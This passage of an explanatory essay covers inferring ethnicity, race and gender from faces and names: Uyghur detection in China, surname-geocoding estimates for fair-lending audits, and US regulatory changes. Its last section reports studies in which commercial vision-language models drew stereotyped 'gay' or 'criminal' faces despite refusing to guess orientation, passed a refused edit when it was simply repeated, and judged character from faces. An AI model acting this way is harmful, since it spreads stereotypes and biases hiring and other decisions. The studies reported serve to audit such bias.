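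The 2017 draft standard required an accuracy of only 70%. Hikvision claimed at least 90% for a list of features that also included glasses and beards, but did not say in its product description how it had tested this. Kingsoft's guide showed a score of 48.7% for a sample face, but this was the software's confidence about one picture, not a measure of how often it was right.

Even 90% accuracy would be poor in a city with few Uyghurs. Suppose software checks 500,000 faces in a month and one in 1,000 belongs to a Uyghur. The table shows the result if the software classifies the same percentage of Uyghur and other faces correctly.

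| Faces classified correctly | Uyghur faces flagged | Other faces flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 350 | 149,850 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 450 | 49,950 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 500 | 0 | 100% |

In a town where half the faces are Uyghur, 90% of the alerts from the 90% detector would be correct.

### Appearance, registration and religious practice

A detector responds to appearance, which doesn't always match official ethnicity. IPVM once had to correct an article about Uyghur detection because its picture showed a man from the Hui, another Muslim minority.

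When police could check someone's identity, registration mattered more than appearance. ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* (2020) describes what happened to Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student who was not Han. At a shopping mall checkpoint in China in 2019, she scanned her identity card and looked into the camera, and an alarm sounded. She then remembered that outside her police precinct she was supposed to say she had forgotten her card and act like a wealthy Han student. The guards might have believed her because of how she looked, but her card linked her to a police file.

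Religious practice is also distinct from ethnicity, because many Uyghurs are not devout and many devout Muslims are not Uyghur. The authorities in one Xinjiang county ordered facial recognition cameras for the entrances of all 967 mosques. TechCentral reports that a police app in Xinjiang matched faces to identity photographs and used religious affiliation, among many other things, to flag people as suspicious. A Dahua document from 2020 mentions tracking "Uyghurs with hidden terrorist inclinations". It is unknown how the system was supposed to recognize them, but Healy cites reports that the authorities could suspect someone just for having a full beard or going to a mosque.

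The police were therefore interested in appearance, registered ethnicity and religious practice. Most plausibly, they used appearance as a proxy for registered ethnicity when a camera recorded someone they had not identified, and used religious practice to decide which Uyghurs to treat as especially dangerous. They could do this even though ethnicity may be as unstable a category as race, because the state had already assigned each person an official ethnicity.

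### Would a perfect detector be better?

IPVM warned that Uyghur detection would probably make serious errors. Police may stop a Han or Hui man whom the software mistakes for a Uyghur, and false alerts could lead to many such stops. But a Han man can usually end the stop by showing his identity card, which lists ethnicity, while a Uyghur's card would confirm the alert.

A more accurate detector would be worse for Uyghurs, so error isn't the main fault. In the example above, going from 90% to 100% accuracy would spare people who aren't Uyghur 49,950 false alerts, but it would also flag the 50 Uyghur faces that the software had missed. Every alert would then be for a Uyghur, which would make the detector much more useful to the police. At 90%, there are 111 false alerts for every correct one, and officers might stop paying attention, so the errors give Uyghurs some protection.

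The police conclude from the camera image that the person is Uyghur and that a Uyghur deserves suspicion. Better software makes only the first conclusion more reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,100 of the 11 million Uyghurs were planning an attack. Software that identified Uyghurs perfectly would flag 9,999 innocent people for every attacker, and it would miss every attacker who wasn't Uyghur. James Leibold, an expert on ethnicity in China, told Coda Story that this kind of pre-emptive profiling violates the presumption of innocence.

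China defends its surveillance in Xinjiang as counterterrorism. If that is the purpose, the main fault is still error, because it is a mistake to infer from a person's ethnicity that they are dangerous. But a government that wants to monitor Uyghurs because they are Uyghurs doesn't need that inference. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told IPVM that the technology singles out one group "for the purpose of persecution". If so, the police could be making no mistake, and a correct label would allow them to harm the person. This is a real case of the oppressive state that Dong and Wang imagined, whose predictions are valid but have no legitimate authority.

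China's Foreign Ministry has said that the country's use of facial recognition is legal, goes no further than in America and Europe, and is "not targeting any particular ethnic groups". The tenders that name Uyghurs contradict the claim about ethnic groups.

Uyghur-detection software may make little difference in Xinjiang, where police already have identity checks, informers and files. None of the documents about the detectors shows what happened to someone after an alert, so it is hard to say how much harm the detectors added. They probably matter most outside Xinjiang, where Uyghurs are a small minority and officers could not check everyone's identity card. Jim Harper, a security expert quoted by Gizmodo, said that officials used to have to ask for people's papers and now "don't need to ask".

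### Research papers and retractions

Academics also worked on detecting ethnicity from faces. Researchers at Xinjiang University began building a database of at least 800 Uyghur and Kazakh faces, and a paper at a 2016 conference in China reported better ways to tell Uyghur faces from Han ones. In 2018 a journal owned by the American publisher Wiley published a study by Wanquan Liu of Curtin University in Australia and four colleagues in China. They had photographed 100 Uyghur, 100 Tibetan and 100 Korean students at Dalian Minzu University.

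IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards* reports that the study's best accuracy was 78%, from an area of the face that included the eyes, nose and mouth. Random guessing among three equal groups would be right a third of the time. The students were 18 to 22 years old and posed in good light, and none was Han, so the result does not show how well a street camera could pick out a Uyghur in a mostly Han crowd.

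The study drew wide criticism after Os Keyes, who wrote *The Misgendering Machines*, posted about it in 2019. Wiley replied that the article was about "a specific technology, not any application of that technology", and that research is richer when it goes beyond white faces. Prindle Institute's *AI and Pure Science* traces the first argument to the old distinction between pure and applied science. That distinction fits this study badly, because Liu and colleagues had named border control and public security as promising uses, as Needham reported for Reuters. The second argument resembles the case for more representative data after *Gender Shades*, but this study used the students' faces to improve ethnicity recognition, and it is doubtful that Uyghurs benefit from that. Coda Story found no evidence that police or surveillance companies had used the study.

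Curtin University concluded in 2021 that Liu had not obtained informed consent or the required ethics approval, and asked Wiley to retract the article. In a note about *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022), Wiley removed Liu's affiliation with Curtin but said that Dalian Minzu University had approved the research. The approval letter, which IPVM had obtained, was dated two months after the researchers submitted the article. The consent form did not tell students that the purpose was to recognize ethnicity.

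Wiley issued an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers, instead of a retraction. *Correction to "Expression of Concern"* (2024) questions the researchers' statement that they took the photographs in 2014, because pictures from the same collection seem to appear in work from 2010 and 2012.

Other publishers went further. The engineering association IEEE retracted a study based on the same faces because its authors had deleted the database and did not say whether the students had consented. *Curtin University lobbies for retraction of unethical AI study* (Belot, 2021) reports that the university had pressed for such retractions. Springer Nature retracted two articles involving Uyghurs on ethics grounds in 2021. For Better Science (2021) describes the retraction of a genetic study of Tibetan ancestry that used blood samples, and says researchers disagreed with similar retractions.

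The editors objected mostly to how researchers had obtained the data, not to the aim of recognizing Uyghurs. Yves Moreau, a Belgian engineering professor who campaigned for the Wiley article's retraction, wants publishers to block some research on vulnerable groups altogether. Consent rules cannot do this, because they protect only the students in the photographs. The software could be used on millions of other Uyghurs, whose consent researchers do not have to seek.

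## Estimating race from names and addresses to detect discrimination

Chinese police wanted to know people's ethnicity in order to treat ethnic groups differently. American lenders and regulators, by contrast, have estimated race to check whether lenders treat racial groups equally. They use names and addresses instead of faces, and lenders may not use the estimates to decide who gets a loan.

### The law that makes lenders guess

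The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. Checking for racial discrimination means comparing what happens to applicants of different races. Mortgage lenders can do this because they ask applicants for their race and report the answers. Companies that offer car loans and other non-mortgage credit are generally not allowed to collect this information, according to *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending.

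Keeping race off loan applications makes it harder for loan officers to discriminate, but also makes discrimination harder to detect. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes a narrow exception that lets lenders invite applicants to state their race voluntarily, as long as lenders use the answer only for compliance checks. Health insurers' records have a similar gap because insurers can ask new members about race but not existing ones.

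The CFPB estimated each borrower's race because it lacked that data. It used the estimates to support a $98 million case in 2013 against Ally, a large car lender, over discriminatory loan pricing. Republicans in Congress called the method "junk science", partly because studies had found that it exaggerated racial disparities.

### Surname geocoding, step by step

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimates a person's race from their surname and address. Marc Elliott and colleagues introduced it in 2009 for health research. It starts with Census Bureau figures for the share of people with that surname who belong to each racial group, then updates those shares using the person's address.

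Write *r* for race, *s* for surname and *g* for the place where someone lives. The rules of probability give

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*s*) × P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*, *s*) / P(*s*, *g*).

P(*s*) and P(*s*, *g*) are the same for every race, so they don't affect how the races compare. The difficult term is P(*g* | *r*, *s*), the share of people with a given race and surname who live in the place. The census doesn't publish it. BISG therefore assumes that surname and place are independent given race, meaning that among people of one race, those with a particular surname are no more likely than others to live there. The difficult term then becomes P(*g* | *r*), which census counts do provide, and

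P(*r* | *s*, *g*) ∝ P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, one calculates the product for every race and divides each by their sum.

For Black Americans, P(*g* | *r*) is the share of all Black Americans who live in the neighborhood. It is easy to confuse with the share of the neighborhood's residents who are Black. Using that second share would count each group's national size twice, because the surname figures already reflect it.

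Suppose a surname is split evenly between groups A and B, and that a neighborhood is home to 0.04% of group A and 0.01% of group B. Living there is four times as likely for a member of group A, so the probability that a resident with this surname belongs to A is

(0.5 × 0.0004) / (0.5 × 0.0004 + 0.5 × 0.0001) = 0.8.

Suppose 100 people with that surname live in that neighborhood. A lender that labels each person with the more likely group will count 100 members of A and none of B, and will be wrong about 20 people. If it adds up the probabilities instead, it will count 80 members of A and 20 of B. These totals are right if the probabilities are, but the lender still doesn't know which 20 people belong to B. Estimates like these can therefore describe the makeup of a group well even when they are unreliable for labeling individuals.

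Mortgage records can be used to test these estimates because they include the race and ethnicity applicants reported. Zhang (2018), an economist at a federal bank regulator, found in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies* that BISG predicted reported race better than surname or address alone. Rata Associates' *BISG Proxy Methodology* (2026) quotes a CFPB test in which adding up applicants' probabilities of being Hispanic overestimated the number of Hispanic applicants by 4%.

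The independence assumption is not strictly true. Americans named Lee may be white, Black or Asian. Asian Americans named Lee often have Korean or Chinese ancestors and rarely Indian ones, so they are more likely than Asian Americans in general to live in a Koreatown. BISG does not account for this, so it tends to underestimate the chance that a Lee in Koreatown is Asian. In the numerical example, if members of A with that surname were nine times as likely to live in the neighborhood, instead of four times, the correct probability would be 90%. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes an improvement proposed by Philip Greengard and Andrew Gelman, who use state voter files to measure how surnames and locations are related.

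### Two ways to get the gap wrong

Regulators mostly care about the gap between groups, such as the difference in approval rates, and correct totals don't guarantee a correct gap. Chen and colleagues compare two ways of estimating it. The threshold method labels a person once the probability of one group is high enough, drops anyone who doesn't reach the threshold, and compares the labeled groups. The weighted method counts someone with an 80% probability as 0.8 of a member of A and 0.2 of a member of B. If *pᵢ* is the probability that person *i* belongs to A, and *yᵢ* is 1 for an approved loan and 0 for a refusal, the weighted approval rate for A is

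(*p*₁*y*₁ + *p*₂*y*₂ + … + *pₙyₙ*) / (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ*).

Their examples use two neighborhoods with 100 applicants each. In the rich neighborhood, 70 applicants belong to A and 30 to B. In the poor one, 30 belong to A and 70 to B. The auditor has only addresses, so with a 50% threshold, the auditor labels everyone in the rich neighborhood A and everyone in the poor one B.

Suppose the lender approves every rich applicant and no poor ones. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. The threshold method gives 100% and 0%, because it counts the 30 approved members of B as A and the 30 refused members of A as B. The weighted method gives the correct gap of 40 points.

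It fails when the lender treats neighbors differently by race. In Chen and colleagues' other example, the lender favors B. It approves 80% of B and 70% of A in the rich neighborhood, and 30% of B and 20% of A in the poor one. The last row of the table reverses that preference. All gaps are in percentage points.

| Lender's policy | True gap | Threshold method | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|
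| Considers only income | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favors B among neighbors | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Favors A among neighbors | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |

The weighted method in effect assigns everyone in a neighborhood the neighborhood's average approval rate. When the lender favors A, this average is too low for A and too high for B, so the estimated gap is too small. In general, the method is accurate if race makes no difference to the outcome among people who share the same name and address data, which an auditor looking for discrimination can't assume.

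Chen and colleagues then tested the methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which included applicants' self-reported race. They estimated race from the census tract alone, because the public data omit surnames. The threshold method overestimated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and the weighted method underestimated them.

The threshold method went wrong because it labeled applicants Black only if they lived in tracts with a large Black majority, and Black applicants there had lower approval rates than Black applicants elsewhere. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made the overestimate worse and left 63% of applicants unlabeled. The weighted method went wrong because most people lived in tracts where white applicants did better than their Black or Hispanic neighbors, as in the last row of the table.

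This supports the critics' complaint that such methods can exaggerate disparities, but only for the threshold version. The result may also differ for full BISG, since surnames can distinguish neighbors of different races. In its 2014 report, the CFPB did not explain how it turned its probabilities into estimated gaps, so outsiders could not easily tell which bias to expect.

Using both methods can help because the true gap may lie between the two estimates, as it did in the mortgage data and in the last row. But when the lender favored B, both estimates were too high. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, the threshold method could err in either direction. An auditor needs some outside evidence about how a lender treats neighbors before using the two estimates as upper and lower limits on the true gap.

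### Testing names against people's own answers

Researchers and companies also use software to infer gender from names. If 77% of the people called Leslie in a reference list are women, the software gives every Leslie a 77% chance of being a woman. Most users then label them all women, which is wrong for the other 23%.

Adding up the probabilities avoids this error only if the people in the study resemble those in the list. Women make up 56% of the American Sociological Association, but 83% of its section on sex and gender and 33% of its section on mathematical sociology. Software that relied on the names of the whole membership would probably undercount women in the first section and overcount them in the second.

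Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) give these examples in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*. They surveyed people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals between 2015 and 2020, and compared how 19,924 scholars identified themselves with the output of four gender tools and four race tools. The table shows results for the most popular gender tool, Genderize.io, and the most accurate race tool, predictrace.

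| What the tool inferred | Group | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Everyone | 4.6% |
| Gender | Chinese men | 13% |
| Gender | Chinese women | 43% |
| Gender | Transgender people | 57% |
| Gender | Non-binary people | 100% |
| Race | Everyone | 14% |
| Race | White, Chinese, Vietnamese and Korean people | Under 10% each |
| Race | Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern or North African people | More than half of each |

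Genderize.io mislabeled women 3.5 times as often as men (about 7% versus 2%). Of the transgender people it misgendered, 92% were also non-binary, and the tool had no label for them. It misgendered only 8% of transgender men. For transgender people, names may be better evidence of gender than faces, because many choose a name that expresses their gender.

Chinese scholars' race was easy to infer from their names, but their gender was hard to infer. Written Chinese often distinguishes men's names from women's, but spelling the names in the Latin alphabet can remove that information, and more training data cannot recover it. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of a masculine name and a feminine name that are both written "Zhang Wei" in English.

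Black scholars were hard to identify by name because slavery left many Black and white Americans with the same surnames. Requiring a higher probability before assigning a race to a name makes this problem worse. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski et al., 2022) found that such thresholds can lead researchers to undercount Black authors, since few have names strongly associated with one group.

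These error rates don't apply directly to BISG. The race tool didn't use addresses, which are especially informative about Black Americans because many American neighborhoods are segregated. Social scientists who publish in English also differ from people who apply for car loans. But Lockhart and colleagues counted the race tools' partly correct answers as correct, which lowered the error rates.

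They also found that errors varied within racial groups, which is their most troubling result for auditors. The tool's accuracy depended on whether scholars' parents had gone to college or had PhDs, and the effect was opposite for Black and Indian scholars. (The article is inconsistent about which group had which effect.) An auditor therefore can't correct the errors by making the same adjustment for everyone of the same race, particularly in a study of credit, where education and income also affect the outcome.

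Newer tools may have different weaknesses. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) compares language models, including versions of Gemini and Qwen, with older tools built on census, voter and Social Security records. The models receive a full name and a country, so they can in principle take into account that Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in the United States.

### The case against reading identity from names

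In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) object to using names in this way at all. Their paper is about language software, not lending, but most of its arguments apply to both. One of the four researchers, Os Keyes, also wrote *The Misgendering Machines*.

They argue that names are mostly evidence about the people who gave them. Parents follow or resist the customs of their time and place when they choose a name. Colonial governments forced Western names on Indigenous people, and immigrants may pick names that protect their children from discrimination. People also change their names when they marry, convert or transition. Ana, the hypothetical woman with a Black Dominican father and a white mother, might have the surname Reyes, and BISG would probably classify her as Hispanic, although she ticks "Black" on forms. If she married a Mr. Novak and took his name,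 her estimated race would change even though she still ticked "Black".

Ambiguous names create another problem. If a tool rates a name as 60% female and labels everyone who has it a woman, it mislabels every man with that name. Researchers who leave those people out change who is in the study. Lenders face the same choice. Chen and colleagues' 90% threshold excluded most applicants, and those who remained were not typical of their groups.

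Gautam and colleagues add that nobody can know how often the inferences fail to match people's identities without asking some of those people. Lockhart and colleagues' figures are weak evidence about error rates for users in India, or for American authors in another century. The need to ask people is a strong objection to studies that report no comparison with self-identified categories. It is a weaker objection to BISG, because regulators can compare its estimates with the race that mortgage applicants report, though people who buy cars on credit may differ from mortgage applicants.

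The paper accepts some research on how people perceive names. Lockhart and colleagues likewise approve of a study of whether reviewers treated authors with East Asian names worse than authors with British ones. Reviewers who see only a name can discriminate only by what it suggests to them, so the inferred category is the right one to use even when the author identifies differently. An online lender might be in the same position. A car dealer sees the customer, so race as perceived from appearance may matter more. BISG estimates what people would tick on a census form, not how a dealer perceives their race from their appearance or name.

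Gautam and colleagues conclude that inferring people's identities from names is unacceptable, even for the sake of fairness. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* agrees that asking people is best, but regards automated inference as unavoidable for large historical archives, where researchers can't ask everyone. The disagreement is partly about what happens if nobody makes the inference.

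### The fairness-monitoring dilemma

Without data on race, discrimination can continue undetected. The Urban Institute's *Ethics and Empathy in Using Imputation to Disaggregate Data for Racial Equity* (2021) gives the example of credit bureaus, whose records don't include race. The omission has made it harder to study how credit scores affect racial gaps in homeownership, and to challenge employers who use credit checks to screen applicants.

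Inferring race has drawbacks of its own. It assigns some people to the wrong group, and it creates a sensitive record where none existed. If a bank stores "80% likely to be Black" next to a customer's name, an employee could misuse that record or a hacker could steal it. Such records would be dangerous in the hands of a government like the one that ordered Uyghur detectors, even if some entries were wrong.

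Bad data can also hide the disparities that auditors are looking for. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study in which datasets with pre-assigned categories, some estimated by algorithms, misclassified over 80% of people who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. In Scotland, poor ethnicity records masked a 68% higher COVID-19 risk among white Gypsies and Travellers. If a dataset puts most members of a small group into a larger one, a comparison between groups may show no disparity even when the small group is doing much worse.

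Asking people is the most accurate way to learn how they identify, and it respects their right to decide what to disclose. But some will refuse, perhaps because they fear that a lender will use the answer against them, and those who refuse may differ from those who answer. In Lockhart and colleagues' survey, the tool for inferring race misclassified 51% of the people who gave their race but not their gender, compared with 14% overall. Asking people now also doesn't fill in race where old records lack it.

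Applicants could tell their race to a trusted independent body instead of the lender. The lender would send that body its loan decisions, and the body would report only the gap in approval rates between racial groups. Cryptographers have proposed ways to keep the applicants' answers encrypted throughout the calculation, but Chen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that secure systems for this were lacking. Applicants would still have to trust the arrangement enough to answer. The body would also need to withhold results for very small groups, because an approval rate for a group of one reveals that person's outcome.

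The remaining option is to infer race but never produce a label for anyone. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses quantification, a set of techniques for estimating how common a group is in a sample without classifying each member correctly. A simple version corrects a classifier's count for its known errors. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of the people in group B and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. If it flags a share *f* of a sample, the true share of B is

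(*f* − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10).

Say it flags 170 of 1,000 approved applicants and 310 of 1,000 refused ones. The corrected numbers are 100 and 300. So the lender approved 100 of 400 people in B (25%) and 900 of the 1,600 others (about 56%), a gap of 31 points. Without the correction, the approval rates would have appeared to be 35.4% and 54.6%, a gap of only 19 points.

The correction assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rate among approved and refused applicants. Lockhart and colleagues' finding about parents' education gives reason to doubt this, because education is linked to income, which is linked to approval. Someone still has to process names and addresses to produce aggregate estimates, so using them reduces the privacy risk without removing it. An auditor can delete the individual probabilities after calculating the gap.

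Asking applicants their race seems to be the best way to check a lender for discrimination when the law allows it and most people answer. Otherwise, aggregate estimates are defensible if auditors have tested them on similar people who stated their own race, and if they publish how far off the estimated gap between racial groups could be. Labeling individuals is much harder to justify, because an audit doesn't need the labels and they can make the estimated gap less accurate. Europe's AI Act takes a different approach to the legal obstacle by allowing some processing of sensitive data to detect bias.

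### American regulators step back

Whether an estimated gap matters to a lender depends on the law. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal without any intent to discriminate, if it harms one group more than another and the lender can't justify it. The lender who approved only rich applicants ignored race and still produced a gap of 40 points, so it might have to show that it had a good reason to rely on income. The regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had included this principle, as the "effects test", since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the recent changes.

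In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from disparate impact. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, later deferred all its fair-lending examinations until after January 31, 2026, and set out to halt those already under way (Cooley, *OCC to Halt Fair Lending Exams*). In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed removing its rules on discriminatory effects (Ncontracts, *February 2026 Regulatory Update*).

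The CFPB went further on April 22, 2026, with a rule that removed the effects test and declared that the act does not recognize disparate impact. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it had received were opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The rule took effect on July 21. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency will no longer use statistical analyses of disparate impact under the act.

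This change in what counts as discrimination removes the CFPB's main reason to use BISG, but lenders and researchers can still use it to estimate race. Statistics can also still help to show intentional discrimination, though that would be harder to do with BISG. Evidence of intent often comes from similar applicants whom a lender treated differently because of race, and the weighted method understates the gap when a lender favors white applicants over their neighbors.

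The government is also collecting less self-reported data. On May 1, 2026, the CFPB narrowed its rule on small-business lending. Under the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, covered lenders no longer have to report prices or reasons for denial, or use detailed subcategories of race and ethnicity. The agency says this will reduce costs that could make credit more expensive. The change will also make it harder to find a disparity affecting, for example, Filipino but not Chinese business owners.

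Courts have not yet decided whether the April rule is lawful. On May 27 the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued, arguing that the act does permit disparate-impact claims. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that they did not ask the judge to block the rule in the meantime and that the parties will file arguments until January 12, 2027. According to the blog, the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, and the CFPB may well win there because the act lacks the wording that usually supports such claims. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed another lawsuit on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

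Some states are moving in the opposite direction. Illinois wrote disparate impact into state law in 2026 (Ncontracts, 2026, *September 2026 Regulatory Update*), and California's legislature passed a bill that would let the state step up enforcement in lending and housing (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). A national lender may therefore still need to estimate its customers' race to find out whether a racial gap in its lending breaks one state's law, even though the same gap would no longer concern the CFPB.

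## Vision-language models and the labeling of generated faces

There is no person behind a generated face to report a race or gender, so nobody can check its labels the way regulators can check their estimates of borrowers' race against what mortgage applicants report. Researchers still use generated faces to test vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, images or both. They also count generated faces by race and gender to find out whom image generators tend to depict.

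### Refusing to guess, agreeing to draw

Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, showed 150 AI-generated faces to two commercial models, one from Google's Gemini family and one from OpenAI, and asked whether each person was gay or straight. Both models consistently refused to answer, typically on the grounds that a photograph can't show sexual orientation. When shown two faces and asked which person was more likely to be gay, Gemini refused 92% of the time and OpenAI's model 91%. One of these refusals still included a partial answer, that the second face had "features often associated with the LGBTQ community".

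The models complied much more often when asked to edit faces. The researchers took 1,002 AI-generated faces and asked each model for eight versions of each, making the face look Hispanic, Asian, Black or White and either gay or straight, for a total of 8,016 requests per model. The instructions ruled out extra people, flags and symbols because models in a pilot study had sometimes signaled sexual orientation by adding a partner or a rainbow flag. Gemini refused five requests. OpenAI's model refused about 24%, with rates from 17% to 30% depending on which collection the face came from.

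OpenAI's model refused more often when the request included "gay" instead of "straight", and more often for Asian and Hispanic versions than for Black and White ones. It sometimes refused a request but carried it out when the researchers repeated it, so a user might obtain the picture by trying again. Using photographs of real people made little difference to the refusal rates. In a small check on 100 such photographs, Gemini refused 2.75% of requests and OpenAI's model refused 21.25%.

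The main tests ended in January 2026. An informal repeat of some requests, as late as August 31, gave similar results. Both companies have released newer models since the main tests, and Datta and colleagues expect that some later versions will no longer behave this way. In March, the web version of OpenAI's model was already refusing such edits, but the web version of Gemini was not.

Some of the refusals refer to safety guidelines, and others refer to the possibility that an edit could reinforce stereotypes. These explanations are weak evidence of what Google's or OpenAI's written policies require, because the models generate them. Both models refused to guess a stranger's sexual orientation, but usually drew a face to match a stated orientation.

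Datta and colleagues see a gap in the safeguards here. Refusing to guess doesn't strictly contradict drawing stereotypes, because an illustrator can draw a stereotype without believing that it identifies anyone. But if the reason for refusing is that such guesses spread stereotypes, it also applies to the drawings.

### What the separability test shows

A model could accept these requests and avoid stereotypes by making the "gay" and "straight" versions look alike. Datta and colleagues checked for this with a separability test. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets of edited images apart, then tested it on equal numbers of images from each set. If the sets didn't differ, the classifier would be right about half the time. As a control, they split each set in two and trained classifiers to tell the halves apart. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, as a range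 over two types of classifier.

| Images compared | Gemini | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| "Gay" and "straight" | 83–84 | 87–88 |
| Two halves of the "straight" set | 50–52 | 51 |
| Two halves of the "gay" set | 50–53 | 50–52 |

Both sets started from the same 1,002 faces, so the difference almost certainly comes from the edits. Accuracy was still 85% after the researchers cropped the images to the face, so the difference isn't just in the background. Facial expression explains part of the difference. Among images from OpenAI's model with fairly neutral expressions, accuracy fell to 72%, which is still well above chance.

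The test provides no evidence about real gay or straight people, because there are none in the data. The labels are words from the researchers' requests. If a model had put a green hat on every face it was asked to make gay, the classifier would have scored 100%, but that score wouldn't be evidence that gay people wear green hats. The scores of 83% to 88% therefore can't support Wang and Kosinski's claims about real people's dating photographs.

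The test shows that the models draw "gay" and "straight" faces in consistently different ways, but those differences aren't necessarily stereotypes. An analysis of the classifier found that hair carried about half the weight for faces that looked female and about a quarter for faces that looked male. Datta and colleagues connect this to the stereotype of the short-haired lesbian, but their method doesn't show how hair differed between the "gay" and "straight" faces.

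Their evidence from written descriptions is more direct. They gave the edited images back to the models, without mentioning the edits, and asked for a short sketch of each person as a character in a novel. In 28,472 sketches, jobs in fashion and theater were more common for faces edited to look gay, and sports such as soccer were more common for faces edited to look straight. Models that refused to infer orientation from a face thus described people differently depending on the orientation requested in the edit.

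The result for race was even clearer. A classifier could tell faces edited to look Hispanic from faces edited to look White 99.8% of the time, while FairFace's race classifier matched the annotators' label for only about a quarter of real Latino faces. FairFace's task was harder, with seven categories instead of two, but the gap suggests that the edited faces vary much less in appearance than real Latin Americans do.

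The researchers also asked the models for faces of people "with a criminal record". At first, a classifier could distinguish these from faces of people without one about 97% of the time, because the models had added police placards and mugshot backgrounds. Mugshot collections gave classifiers similar cues in earlier "criminality" studies. After the researchers forbade such props, the accuracy was about 77% for Gemini and 86% for OpenAI's model, so the faces themselves still differed. Both models carried out more than 97% of these revised requests. Qwen, an open model that refused no requests, generated clearly different faces for gay and straight people, but its faces for people with and without a criminal record hardly differed. A stereotype that appears in one model's images may therefore be absent from another's.

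### Chatbots as judges of character

The same kind of model that won't label someone as gay or straight may readily identify who looks like a serial killer. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) reports 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 trials on four models. Most used pairs of computer-generated faces from earlier psychological research. To make these faces, psychologists had asked people to rate many faces, found the features that went with high ratings for competence or trustworthiness, and strengthened or weakened those features in artificial faces.

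Lehr and colleagues asked the models which of two people was more competent. They also asked which person to hire as a university president, whose startup to invest in, and who should manage a retirement portfolio. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model chose the face that people tend to rate as more competent.

| Model | "More competent" | Hiring and investment |
|---|---|---|
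| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5 | 94.3 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7 | 87.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0 | 89.4 |

The three newer models relied on looks more than GPT-4o did when giving advice. GPT-4o chose the competent-looking face 98% of the time when the two faces differed most and 70% when they differed least, which suggests that it was responding to facial features rather than recalling particular pictures. When shown two monkeys, it chose the one people had rated "nicer" as more trustworthy in 66% of trials.

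GPT-4o chose the less trustworthy-looking person 69% of the time when asked who was more likely to be a serial killer, be arrested for human trafficking or run a Ponzi scheme. Lehr and colleagues had already dropped the questions it would not answer, so this result doesn't show how often the model refuses them. They also offered only two choices and told the models to rely on instinct when unsure, so a recruiter who asked an open question might get a more cautious reply.

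These percentages measure how often the model agreed with people's typical first impressions, not how accurate it was, because the people in the pictures don't exist. According to the research that Lehr and colleagues cite, such impressions have little or no basis in people's actual character.

The models predicted nothing that could turn out to be true or false. The word "predict" in the headline of Dolan's (2026) report, *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality*, obscures this.

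Lehr and colleagues suggest that the models exaggerate human bias. They estimate that people would choose the competent-looking face about 63% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 88% of the time. But they derived the human figure from ratings of single faces, not from people choosing between faces, and the ratings came from many people who disagree with one another. One model asked the same question repeatedly will be more consistent. That consistency could still do harm. An applicant whom one interviewer dislikes can try another employer, but that may not help if many employers use the same model.

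The results also show that the models' safeguards can be narrow. Lehr and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4o, when advising on hiring, did not rate men more highly for male-dominated jobs. Yet people see the competent-looking faces as more masculine, so a model that prefers those faces could favor men without mentioning gender. Lehr and colleagues suggest keeping photographs out of high-stakes decisions, which would be a simple remedy in hiring.

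When pictures show more than a face, other cues can affect a model's answers more than ethnicity and gender do. In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) generated 500 faces and made about 50 versions of each, changing one feature at a time. They asked six open models to choose a word from each of 25 pairs, such as "honest" and "fraudulent" or "wealthy" and "poor". Of the features they changed, clothing style shifted the answers most. Among the differences between the original faces, age and body type affected the answers about twice as much as ethnicity and gender, and the models judged elderly and obese people less favorably.

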